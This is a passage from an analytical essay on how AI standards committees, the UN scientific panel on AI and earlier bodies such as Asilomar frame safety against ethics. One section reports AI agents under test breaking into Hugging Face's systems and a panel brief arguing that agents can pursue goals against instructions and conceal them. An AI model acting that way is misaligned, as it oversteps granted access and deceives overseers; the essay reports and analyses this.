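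Both counts could be right about the same people if the 24 consultants called themselves independents on the questionnaire. The business share would then fall from 55 to 38 per cent, and everyone else would make up 62 per cent. The questionnaire's results are on a platform closed to the public, so outsiders cannot check how consultants answered or how many members responded.

The national bodies do the voting, and their committees look less balanced. In Britain, which still takes part despite leaving the EU, Corporate Europe Observatory counted two civil society members out of 89. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a delegation's leader has to present the position its national committee agreed on.

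### One requirement, from law to clause

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is "acceptable". The Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable, a question familiar to safety engineers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are answering it in a draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228.

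JTC 21 first had to decide whose risks its standards should address. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers risk to the organisation that uses it. An expert who sat on both JTC 21 and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international definition of risk would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. American technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited, as its quality management standard. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable, partly because of how it defined risk. JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. The scope of the risk management draft, as published by BSI, the British standards body, now excludes "managing risk faced by organizations".

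According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, the draft then sets out a procedure to help providers identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them and monitor whether the controls work. Providers must also set objective criteria for which risks they will accept, but the draft does not specify acceptable levels.

Suppose two companies each test a recruitment tool on 10,000 qualified applicants with local-sounding names and 10,000 with foreign-sounding names. Each tool wrongly rejects 400 people in the first group and 600 in the second, or 4 and 6 per cent. The first company decided beforehand to accept a gap of no more than one percentage point, so it has to fix its tool. The second allowed three points, so its tool passes. Both limits are objective in the sense that anyone can check whether a tool meets them, yet only one company has to act on the same gap.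 A regulator could find the second company's limit too lax under the Act, but most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so the regulator might not see the limit until someone complained.

| Value judgement | What the draft's scope does with it |
|---|---|
| Whose risk counts? | Settles it: the health, safety and rights of people, not the company's own risks |
| How serious is the risk? | Turns it into an estimate that the provider makes by a set procedure |
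| How much risk is acceptable? | Leaves it to the provider, who must state objective criteria |
| Should software rank job applicants at all? | Does not ask |

The procedure omits the last question because it begins with an AI system that someone intends to sell. The AI Act bans some uses outright, but for the rest, the provider asks how to control the risks of its product. Redefining a right as a risk can also leave out what matters to the individual. A rejected applicant wants to know whether the employer treated her fairly, and she cannot tell that from a low error rate across 10,000 people.

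A companion draft on bias gives companies discretion even over which biases to look for. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* lists bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" as part of the draft's scope. If the specification for an interview tool didn't say that accents should not affect the score, bias against some accents would not contradict it. The scope also refers to the context of the AI Act, so other clauses may close this gap.

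There are good reasons not to put a single numerical limit on discrimination in the standard. The same limit could hardly suit both exam marking and border control, and a private committee has little authority to decide how much discrimination society should tolerate. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC made the second point to Corporate Europe Observatory, objecting to private organisations deciding about fundamental rights. But omitting the limit leaves the decision to the company selling the product, which has even less authority to make it. Omitting the limit also fits badly with the Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards, which calls for wording clear enough to rule out arbitrary choices.

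### Are safety researchers scarce too?

Corporate Europe Observatory sorted people by employer, so its count does not show how many specialise in bias or in loss of control. Other evidence suggests that rights specialists are better represented on JTC 21 than researchers who study catastrophic risk. The European Commission named 5Rights, which works on children's rights online; Equinet, a network of equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit as examples of active civil society groups. None of these focuses mainly on catastrophic risk, though other groups may also take part.

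The committee's remit probably explains much of this. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems, while the detailed rules for general-purpose models went into the Code of Practice. Yoshua Bengio, who advised Britain's Taskforce, helped chair the drafting of that code. A researcher worried about loss of control could therefore spend time more usefully on the code than on JTC 21.

Rights specialists are a minority on JTC 21, where companies and consultancies hold far more of the seats. There is no sign that safety researchers took the specialists' places, so rivalry between AI safety and AI ethics cannot explain why they are a minority. The boundary-work between technical and political questions matters more here. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had convinced legislators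 to treat a social issue as a technical problem. Industry did lobby on the AI Act, but the EU had been handing the details of product law to standards committees for decades, so legislators may not have needed much convincing.

Standards can also define expertise. In autumn 2025, national bodies sought comments on a draft European standard called *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (Lithuanian Standards Board, 2025). If employers and governments adopt it, a standards committee will help decide who counts as an ethics expert. In Gieryn's terms, this could be a route to monopoly, because a profession that sets entry requirements can use them to exclude rivals.

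### The standards in late 2026

The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025. That October, with most of them late, CEN and CENELEC adopted measures that their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called exceptional. A small group of "already-active experts" would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. A draft that did well enough in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote, but any comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version of the standard.

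These measures changed who had influence over the text, at least on paper. The public could still comment, but choosing only people who were already active for the drafting group favoured those who had the resources to attend years of meetings. A rights group that first saw a draft at the enquiry might raise a valid objection that could not affect the version companies would use. Several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. Without a list of who joined the drafting group, outsiders cannot tell whether its balance of interests differed from that of the working groups.

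EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the standards to be finished. National bodies circulated the draft from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). ANEC's experts had contributed from the beginning, so the hurry did not shut out consumer representatives (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026).

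The risk management standard is further behind. Lithuania's public enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to the Lithuanian Standards Board's *AI risk management* (2026). Germany's did not end until 11 November, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the draft for sale from €173.40. The cybersecurity draft went to enquiry in May, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026).

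CEN and CENELEC cut these steps to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the duties that the standards support. The committee could use the extra time to address enquiry comments in the first version of each remaining standard.

### Separating framing from resources

Companies may have more influence on a standard because they can afford to submit more comments, or because other members take technical comments more seriously than comments about rights. A record of every comment, with its author's affiliation and the committee's decision, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

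Suppose companies submit 300 comments on a draft and the committee accepts 90, while rights groups submit 30 and it accepts 9. The committee has accepted 30 per cent from each, so the companies' advantage comes from submitting more comments, which they can do by spending more money. If the committee instead accepts only 3 of the rights groups' comments, framing could plausibly explain the lower rate. Inexperience could too, since newcomers may propose wording that does not fit a standard. The fairest comparison would use comments that ask for the same change, with some presenting it as protecting a right and others as making the system more accurate.

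Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the secrecy that makes standards committees difficult to study. It wanted the Commission to have minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations published. On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

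EU grants to the four stakeholder organisations grew between 2015 and 2023, and their participation in technical work also increased, according to the European Commission. This suggests that funding affects who attends, although new laws had also created more technical work to take part in. It does not show that the organisations changed more of the standards. A change of remit without new funding would test whether framing affects attendance. If the Commission asked JTC 21 for standards on general-purpose models and safety researchers began to attend at their own expense, the remit would be the likely reason.

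The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is the best evidence so far that framing can outweigh resources. The companies had more experts and a finished text, but they lost the argument over how to define risk because the AI Act defined it as harm to people, and the Commission could refuse to cite a standard that defined it differently. The Act gave the Commission no limit on acceptable risk to enforce, and the draft lets the companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

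## How international scientific panels decide what to report

An international scientific panel's influence depends on what it chooses to report and on whether governments believe it. Unlike a standards committee, it cannot give a company legal cover. In 2025 the United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first report in July 2026. A week later, critics argued that the panel had emphasised catastrophic risk, in line with the research of some of its best-known members. However, few of its 40 members specialise in AI safety, and the report has about twice as much on present harms as on catastrophe.

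### From 2,600 applications to 40 members

The idea for the panel came from an earlier UN group, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. That group's task was to advise on how countries should cooperate, so it could recommend policies. Fortune (2024) lists some of them, including a global fund to help researchers and developers get computing power. The group finished its work in 2024 with *Governing AI for Humanity*, which also proposed a permanent scientific panel.

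The new panel has a different remit. Every year it must summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI without telling governments what to do, and it may not cover military uses. It can also publish short thematic briefs on subjects it chooses.

The UN held an open call for members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in autumn 2025. According to the panel's *FAQ*, the call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people. The main criterion was outstanding expertise in AI or a related field. The UN also wanted a mix of disciplines, regional and gender balance, and members from both developing and developed countries. It gave "due consideration" to governments' nominations and allowed no more than two members of any nationality.

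The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Most AI safety specialists probably work in a few countries, so the nationality limit may have kept down their number on the panel. A breakdown of the applications by field would show whether few specialists applied or the UN turned them down.

The General Assembly appointed the whole list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States, which had asked for a recorded vote, voted against, as did Paraguay. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The United States objected to the UN assessing AI at all, which had little to do with the balance between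 safety and ethics. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank. Britain asked the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected two co-chairs. Yoshua Bengio, who has also advised Britain's Taskforce and sits on the EU's Scientific Panel, often warns that people could lose control of AI. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, campaigns for press freedom and reliable information. The two are therefore known for concerns on different sides of the contest between AI safety and AI ethics.

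### What the members work on

*Panel Members*, from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has a short biography of each member. The table groups members by the subjects in their biographies. If a member runs an organisation, its main purpose counts as one of their subjects.

| Subject in the biography | Members | Names |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety or alignment | 2 | Bengio, Nickel |
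| Both AI safety and responsible AI | 1 | Lu |
| Ethics, rights, responsible AI or social effects | 8 | Coeckelbergh, Korolova, Livingstone, Ludermir, Neznamov, Orji, Ravindran, Ressa |
| AI research, computing or applications | 28 | Everyone else |
| Other | 1 | Demirköz, a physicist who uses AI models |

Several of these decisions could have gone the other way. Bengio's biography does not mention safety, but he is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. Maximilian Nickel of Meta leads research on both alignment and "democratic governance", and an ethics researcher could reasonably claim the second subject. Four people in the large group have some connection with ethics:

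- Hoda Heidari has a joint appointment in "Societal Computing".
- Anna Korhonen works on human-centric AI.
- Vukosi Marivate leads a group on data science for social impact.
- Silvio Savarese specialises partly in "AI for Trust".

Tuka Alhanai's work on robust machine learning could count as safety.

If every doubtful case except Nickel's were counted as ethics, that group would have 13 members. The most generous count for safety is 4, a tenth of the panel. The biographies are only a few lines long, and members choose how to describe themselves to the UN, so a member may do safety research without mentioning it. Even so, most of the panel are computer scientists who don't clearly belong to either community. If the panel's writing had simply reflected its membership, it would have been mainly about what AI can do and how people use it.

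### How much space each kind of risk gets

That is largely what happened. The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has 36 pages between its executive summary and its references. These are rough estimates of the space each subject takes up, counting each passage once.

| Main subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| AI that deceives its testers, escapes control or speeds up AI research | 1 |
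| Cyberattacks, biological threats, misuse of open models and oversight of AI agents | 3 |
| Present harms, such as manipulation, deepfakes, dangerous chatbots, surveillance, discrimination and the neglect of most languages | 8 |
| The concentration of AI in a few firms and countries, and what other countries lack | 3 |
| Everything else, including capabilities, benefits, jobs and governance | 21 |

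The first two rows together overstate the coverage of catastrophic risk, since they include cyberattacks, most of which are not catastrophes. They total about four pages, half the space given to present harms. The word "catastrophic" appears only twice before the references.

This is hard to reconcile with part of the criticism by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They wrote that the panel's report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk, while the harms and inequalities of existing systems get "much thinner treatment". They added that this emphasis mirrors the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members, though they did not doubt those members' integrity. They objected that the panel had not explained how it chose and ranked its subjects, so readers could not tell whether the ranking came from a considered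 judgement or from who the members happened to be.

Virginia Dignum disclosed that she had served on the High-Level Advisory Body, which proposed the panel. She also reportedly opposed the section on long-term risks in the EU's 2018 guidelines. She has therefore taken part in the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics herself, but it would be just as fair to ask how the panel chose its subjects if ethics specialists had dominated it.

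Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case about emphasis, which also depends on what comes first. The panel's first finding is that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. The executive summary has a 130-word paragraph on present harms, followed by a slightly longer one, of about 145 words, on catastrophic outcomes. In the body, catastrophic outcomes get only half as much space as present harms, but busy ministers are more likely to read the summary.

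The publicity shifted the emphasis further. On the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the "central warning" is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's capabilities. News organisations put this more starkly, as in Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Journalists might have chosen that angle whatever the panel wrote. In February, before the panel had written anything, Euronews (2026) followed the news of its appointment with a former Anthropic researcher's warning that "the world is in peril".

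The critics are also right that one important present harm, discrimination, gets only a few sentences. Most of the eight pages deal with generative AI, including sexual deepfakes, chatbots that encourage suicidal users and systems that persuade voters. The report has case studies on fatal chatbot conversations, election deepfakes and mistranslated medical advice, but none about a person wrongly refused a job or a welfare payment because of an algorithm. The panel made general-purpose AI its main topic, and it discusses systems built for a single task mostly as a source of benefits, such as earlier diagnosis of disease. A researcher who studies welfare algorithms could therefore find the report thin, even though it covers other present harms at length.

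Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" leaves out the people who build and sell them. But in one passage, which Salvaggio calls sensible, the panel traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

### How a few members can influence a report

The report does partly mirror its members' research, but the overlap extends well beyond AI safety. A whole section argues that AI can erode "the shared reality", which is close to Ressa's concern as a journalist. Children's rights, Sonia Livingstone's subject, come up in several places. The estimate that more than 1,000 neglected languages are ready for AI comes from a paper Korhonen co-wrote. An explanation of why chatbots can be fluent but wrong comes from an article by Bernhard Schölkopf and a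 colleague.

A single specialist may be enough to get a subject into a report, because the other members have little reason to oppose material outside their own fields. The number of specialists in each field would matter more if the panel had to vote on what to leave out.

The members also had very little time. They held one three-day meeting in person and over 60 online between March and the end of June. A ready-made summary of the research is especially useful when time is short, and AI safety had one in the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired. The panel cites the report at least seven times and lists it twice in its references. One citation supports the "evidence dilemma", the panel's point that governments must either act on weak evidence now or wait until it may be too late.

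The countries at Britain's 2023 summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report series. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) covers the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI, according to its abstract. It is the second major edition since 2025 and, like the UN panel, makes no policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

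| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | The countries at the 2023 summit | The UN General Assembly |
| Remit | General-purpose AI: capabilities, emerging risks and safety | All non-military AI: opportunities, risks and impacts |
| Governments' part | 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser | The General Assembly appointed the authors |
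| Writers | Over 100 contributing experts, led by Bengio | 40 members, with Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs |
| Final say over content | The experts | The members |

Bengio led both projects, but in the UN report he and his colleagues wrote about drought forecasts, teacher training and smallpox in Tigrinya as well as the risks of advanced AI. If the chair decided the content, the report should have been mainly about those risks. The UN panel's wider remit probably explains most of the difference, and a co-chair and members with other interests probably contributed too.

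A chair may have more influence over which findings the public hears about. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio spoke at the launch of deceptive AI and catastrophic harm, while Ressa said that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". Each statement is consistent with the report and with the speaker's earlier work.

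Outsiders cannot trace the influence of the people who drafted the text either. The panel thanks three staff from the United Nations University for editing and drafting. It also names nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, including two from the human rights office and three from UNESCO, which has its own recommendation on AI ethics. Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, says several members of its community also contributed. The report does not identify who wrote each section, so readers cannot check whether the safety specialists wrote the passages on loss of control and Livingstone wrote the ones on children, or whether someone else thought those subjects important.

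Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's evidence. The panel warns that developers largely design the tests of their own systems, but it relies on evidence from developers and people close to them. For example, the long case study on cyberattacks depends heavily on what Anthropic published about its own model, though Mozilla supplied the figures for Firefox. The panel could hardly have ignored such evidence, because developers often know things about their models that nobody else does. But it could have labelled each major finding by who produced it and whether anyone independent had checked it.

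### The choice of the first brief

The panel's next publication supports the critics better than the July report does. In July the panel had named child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance among the likely subjects of its thematic briefs, but the first brief, published on 21 September, was about loss of control. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

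In its announcement *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers two interpretations. The immediate lesson is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The "more insidious and grave concern" is that current training can give agents goals of their own, which they pursue against instructions and then conceal.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) asked why the panel started with this case and why it treated it mainly as a failure of alignment. They wanted more attention to corporate oversight and legal liability. Governments need people who study how training shapes a model if the fault lies in the agents' goals, but security auditors and lawyers if it lies in how OpenAI ran its tests.

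The two explanations are compatible. Bengio said that losing control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that permits it. If all three are necessary, either stronger containment or better training would have prevented the break-in on its own. OpenAI was responsible for both. The panel took the company's failure into account but ranked the training problem as more serious, reasoning that today's safeguards may stop working once agents can understand them and plan around them.

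A real break-in is a good reason to change a publication plan, and the EU's Scientific Panel also held a special meeting about such incidents. The UN panel's next few briefs will be better evidence of why it chose its first topic. If it soon turns to child safety and the environment, that choice will look like a response to events. If it keeps returning to loss of control without new incidents, the members' interests will become a more likely explanation. Briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, so the people who propose and draft them may have more influence.

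### Employers and donors

Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article and used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, reports that governments broadly agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. He doubts that they succeeded, because four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Judging by the members' biographies, the four are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Nickel at Meta and Savarese at Salesforce. One of the four is also one of the panel's few safety specialists. Oweke's count covers only American firms, so it leaves out Andrei Neznamov, who works for the Russian bank Sberbank and chairs Russia's AI ethics commission.

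The EU's rules would have kept employees of AI providers off its Scientific Panel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* also recommended a main committee with no direct ties to industry or government. It would have consulted industry and civil society through separate councils, and one option allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. The UN instead requires members to declare any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. But Tucker and colleagues pointed out in July that the panel's report contained no declarations by individual members. The report named the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. Omidyar Network has also funded Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism and disclosed the grant beside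 it.

The dispute grew four days after the brief on loss of control, when Ahmed (2026) reported in Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic, the kind of company the panel assesses. The article was headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*. Such an acknowledgement matters because the UN presents the panel's independence as one of its main strengths, but it does not establish that any donor changed a finding. The brief on OpenAI's agents was unflattering to OpenAI, although a funder who wants governments to worry about powerful AI might still have welcomed it.

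### Rules that would help readers judge

The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. The July report documents disagreement among some outside experts, most clearly economists, whose forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ enormously, but it never describes a disagreement among the panel's own members. According to a disclaimer, the report represents a "broad consensus" and members do not have to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues misquote this as saying that no member endorses every point, but they are right that the disclaimer hides who disagreed about what. The EU's 2018 group was more open, at least admitting in a footnote on superintelligence that its members disagreed.

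Oweke reports that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel would decide its procedures. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries but not this panel's findings, so its members are free to adopt strict rules of their own.

It would be useful for the members to rank possible subjects before anyone starts drafting, and to publish the result. Suppose each member votes for five subjects out of twenty, and loss of control gets 26 votes. The three members whose biographies point to AI safety could supply at most 3 of those, so at least 23 must have come from other people, which would be good evidence of a shared judgement. If loss of control got 6 votes and still led the summary, the co-chairs or drafters would need to explain why. The same test would work for children's rights or neglected languages. Because computer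 scientists form a large majority of the panel, a vote could still reflect its composition, so the members should also publish the totals for each specialism.

When members disagree about a finding, the report could give the number on each side, their reasons and how confident they are. Tucker and colleagues propose something close to this, along with published summaries of meetings. Companies and governments will quote whichever minority suits them, however, and some members may speak less freely. Leaving names out of the summaries would reduce that reluctance. If the report hides the disagreement altogether, a minister cannot tell a finding that nearly everyone supports from one that most members only tolerated.

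To manage financial conflicts of interest, Tucker and colleagues recommend public declarations for every member, full details of donations, and a standing committee that can require people to step aside. Nickel could then contribute his knowledge of alignment but leave the final wording on open models, which Meta has released, to others. Financial declarations would still miss some of the strongest influences on the July report. Members can think highly of their own work without having a financial interest in it, as Bengio might of a report he chaired or Korhonen of a paper on languages. If the panel named each section's authors and marked where they cite their own work, another member could check whether the evidence deserved its prominence.

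## How earlier advisory bodies separated safety from ethics

Most bodies that advise governments on AI are too new for anyone to know what lasting effect their remits will have. Disputes over genetic engineering, human embryos and climate change have run for decades, and in each one somebody had to decide whether the same experts should judge both the physical dangers and the ethical objections. These cases are useful mainly for checking whether something that looks inevitable in AI turned out differently elsewhere. They are a poor guide to how often an arrangement works, because famous cases may not be typical.

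### Asilomar and the escape of bacteria

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

Some of the first people to hear of the plan treated it as an ethical problem. At a summer school in Sicily that year, about eighty people argued until midnight over whether anyone should do such things. Berg wanted to talk about health hazards but "couldn't get a word in edgewise", according to an account that Cobb (2025) quotes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. By July 1974 the focus had shifted to hazards, and Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere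 to defer two kinds of experiment until somebody had evaluated the dangers better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. They also called for an international conference.

The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened it for the organisers. He said the technique was possibly the most potent one available for biological warfare, but that the meeting was "not designed to deal with that question". He also set aside the genetic engineering of people. That left the question of how to stop altered organisms from escaping, which molecular biologists felt able to answer.

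Fredrickson (1991) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Berg took suggestions for the Asilomar conference's guest list but decided it himself. About 150 people came, nearly all leading molecular biologists, along with 16 journalists. The lawyer Harold Green recalls in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking* that he was one of five non-scientists the organisers invited to take part.

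The guest list for the Asilomar conference left out some safety experts as well as ethicists. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. The organisers conceded in their published statement, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), that molecular biologists did not generally study how bacteria survive in nature and would need help from people who did.

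Specialists also watched for restrictions on their own work. Berg's 1974 planning committee had no expert on plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria exchange. Stanley Cohen, who worked on plasmids, feared the committee would single out his field and threatened to write a rival letter. Berg then invited him to sign the committee's letter.

One working group wanted the conference to call for a treaty against altering microbes for any military purpose. The organisers left this out of the draft that participants voted on. Baltimore explained that the omission was deliberate, because participants were split over whether the issue was practical or a philosophical one about free inquiry. As a compromise, Berg proposed that some experiments should not go ahead with the containment then available, which turned an objection to the technique's possible uses into a judgement about laboratory equipment.

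The organisers' main principle was that containment should match the estimated risk and change as evidence came in.

| Experiment | Minimum precautions in 1975 |
|---|---|
| Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | The same, plus restricted access and no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
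| Putting random pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria | Also gloves, negative air pressure and bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| Copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, or genes for toxins | Nobody should do this yet |

Only four or five people voted against the statement, among them James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure. The next day a new advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted it as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

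Advice rarely becomes policy that quickly, but NIH had been the conference's main funder, so its officials were willing to act. They issued full guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines were not law, as Congressional Research Service (1982) explains, but federal agencies could enforce them on anyone they funded, and most companies complied voluntarily. Congress was too divided to pass a law, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

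### Laypeople with a narrow question

The rules did not satisfy everyone who lived near the laboratories. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also asked for a citizens' board to review them.

The city manager, James Sullivan, explained in a letter how he had picked the board (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of biologists because they disagreed about the hazards and few lacked preconceived views. He chose nine residents with different backgrounds, including a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. None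 was a research scientist. Another member was Sheldon Krimsky, a policy specialist at Tufts University who later became a leading critic of Asilomar.

Sullivan asked the board whether research at the second-highest containment level might harm public health in the city. Its tasks included reviewing the federal guidelines, laboratory monitoring and plans for accidents such as fires. The board acknowledged in its report that the controversy raised deep philosophical issues, but said these went beyond its charge.

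The board recommended allowing the research with some extra precautions, and in February 1977 the council passed rules "only slightly more strict" than the federal ones, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's "sober judgement".

The nine residents on the board reached nearly the same answer as the molecular biologists. The containment rules may have been good enough to persuade any careful reader, but the board had also started from the scientists' guidelines and a question about containment. Nobody knows how the same members would have answered if they had been asked whether the research was worth doing.

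Joseph Califano, the health secretary, also ordered the federal committee to take on several non-scientists. Berg was among those who protested, fearing that laypeople would not understand the science (National Library of Medicine). The new members did not bring stricter rules. NIH had already found the original guidelines too restrictive, and it relaxed them substantially at the end of 1978. It probably did so more because of new evidence than because of the new members, since scientists had concluded in 1977 that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ.

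### Model or evasion

Historians disagree about whether Asilomar deserves its reputation. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that Luis Campos, who helped organise a fiftieth-anniversary meeting, described three rival memories of the original. Some people remember a model of scientific responsibility, others a needless interruption of good research, and others an elitist attempt to avoid regulation.

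Fredrickson defended the conference, arguing that people should judge it by what its participants knew in 1975, without counting the accidents that never happened or the benefits that came later. That is a fair rule, but Fredrickson had a stake in the matter because he directed NIH from 1975 to 1981 and established its guidelines.

Krimsky criticised the selection of participants, their unclear decision-making, the limits on discussion and the lack of public involvement. He suggested asking health organisations for nominations, openly inviting papers and including groups concerned with workers' safety, but admitted that the organisers might then have lost control of the issues. The critics were also absent partly by choice. Berg invited Jonathan Beckwith of Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, but Beckwith did not attend. Jonathan King, another member, thought that being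 "one left guy" among 150 would have been a set-up.

The historian Susan Wright listened to recordings of the last session of the 1975 Asilomar conference. Participants repeatedly tried to insert a statement that some experiments were too dangerous to do under any circumstances, and Berg and Baltimore firmly opposed it. Their opposition is strong evidence that the organisers controlled the agenda, but weaker evidence that they hoped to escape regulation altogether, because they had invited lawyers who told the scientists that government would have the final say. Fredrickson adds, however, that a lecture on legal liability made the scientists more determined to close ranks. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the scientists as publicly performing responsibility before anyone else could impose it.

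In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) makes the larger claim that scientific self-government won autonomy in the short run but eventually led to "reactive distrust". The dispute in Cambridge is consistent with this claim. But establishing it would require knowing how much people would have trusted biologists if Asilomar had never happened, and distrust of genetic engineering has had other causes, including the conduct of the companies that sell it.

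The Asilomar conference excluded biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, but both subjects came up again. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the conference, and in 1980 its members agreed that it covered weapons made with recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union had begun a secret programme to make such weapons before Asilomar and continued it despite the treaty, so a statement about weapons from the conference's 150 biologists would probably have achieved little. By February 1990 the federal committee that NIH had created to deal with laboratory hazards was discussing whether doctors could insert marker genes into cancer patients.

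Grace has examined how closely Asilomar resembles efforts to prepare for risks from AI. One large difference is that most of the biologists depended on public grants, so the NIH had a simple means of enforcement. Private companies build the most capable AI models. Biologists could also weaken a bacterium so that it died outside the laboratory, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent to a copied AI model.

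In 1975 recombinant DNA had no practical applications, so the safety question was about an accident that could happen immediately, while the ethical questions were about the future. In AI the order is mostly reversed, with ethical problems already present and safety problems expected later. Someone who cites Asilomar as a reason to deal with safety first could therefore mean either the AI safety community's concerns or the immediate problems that the AI ethics community studies.

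### A budget reserved for ethics

The organisers of the Human Genome Project, the effort to sequence all human DNA, set aside money for ethics research. At the 1988 press conference announcing his appointment as the project's director, James Watson surprised reporters by saying that NIH should pay for work on the project's social and ethical implications. The programme to fund this work began in 1990 and is known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications.

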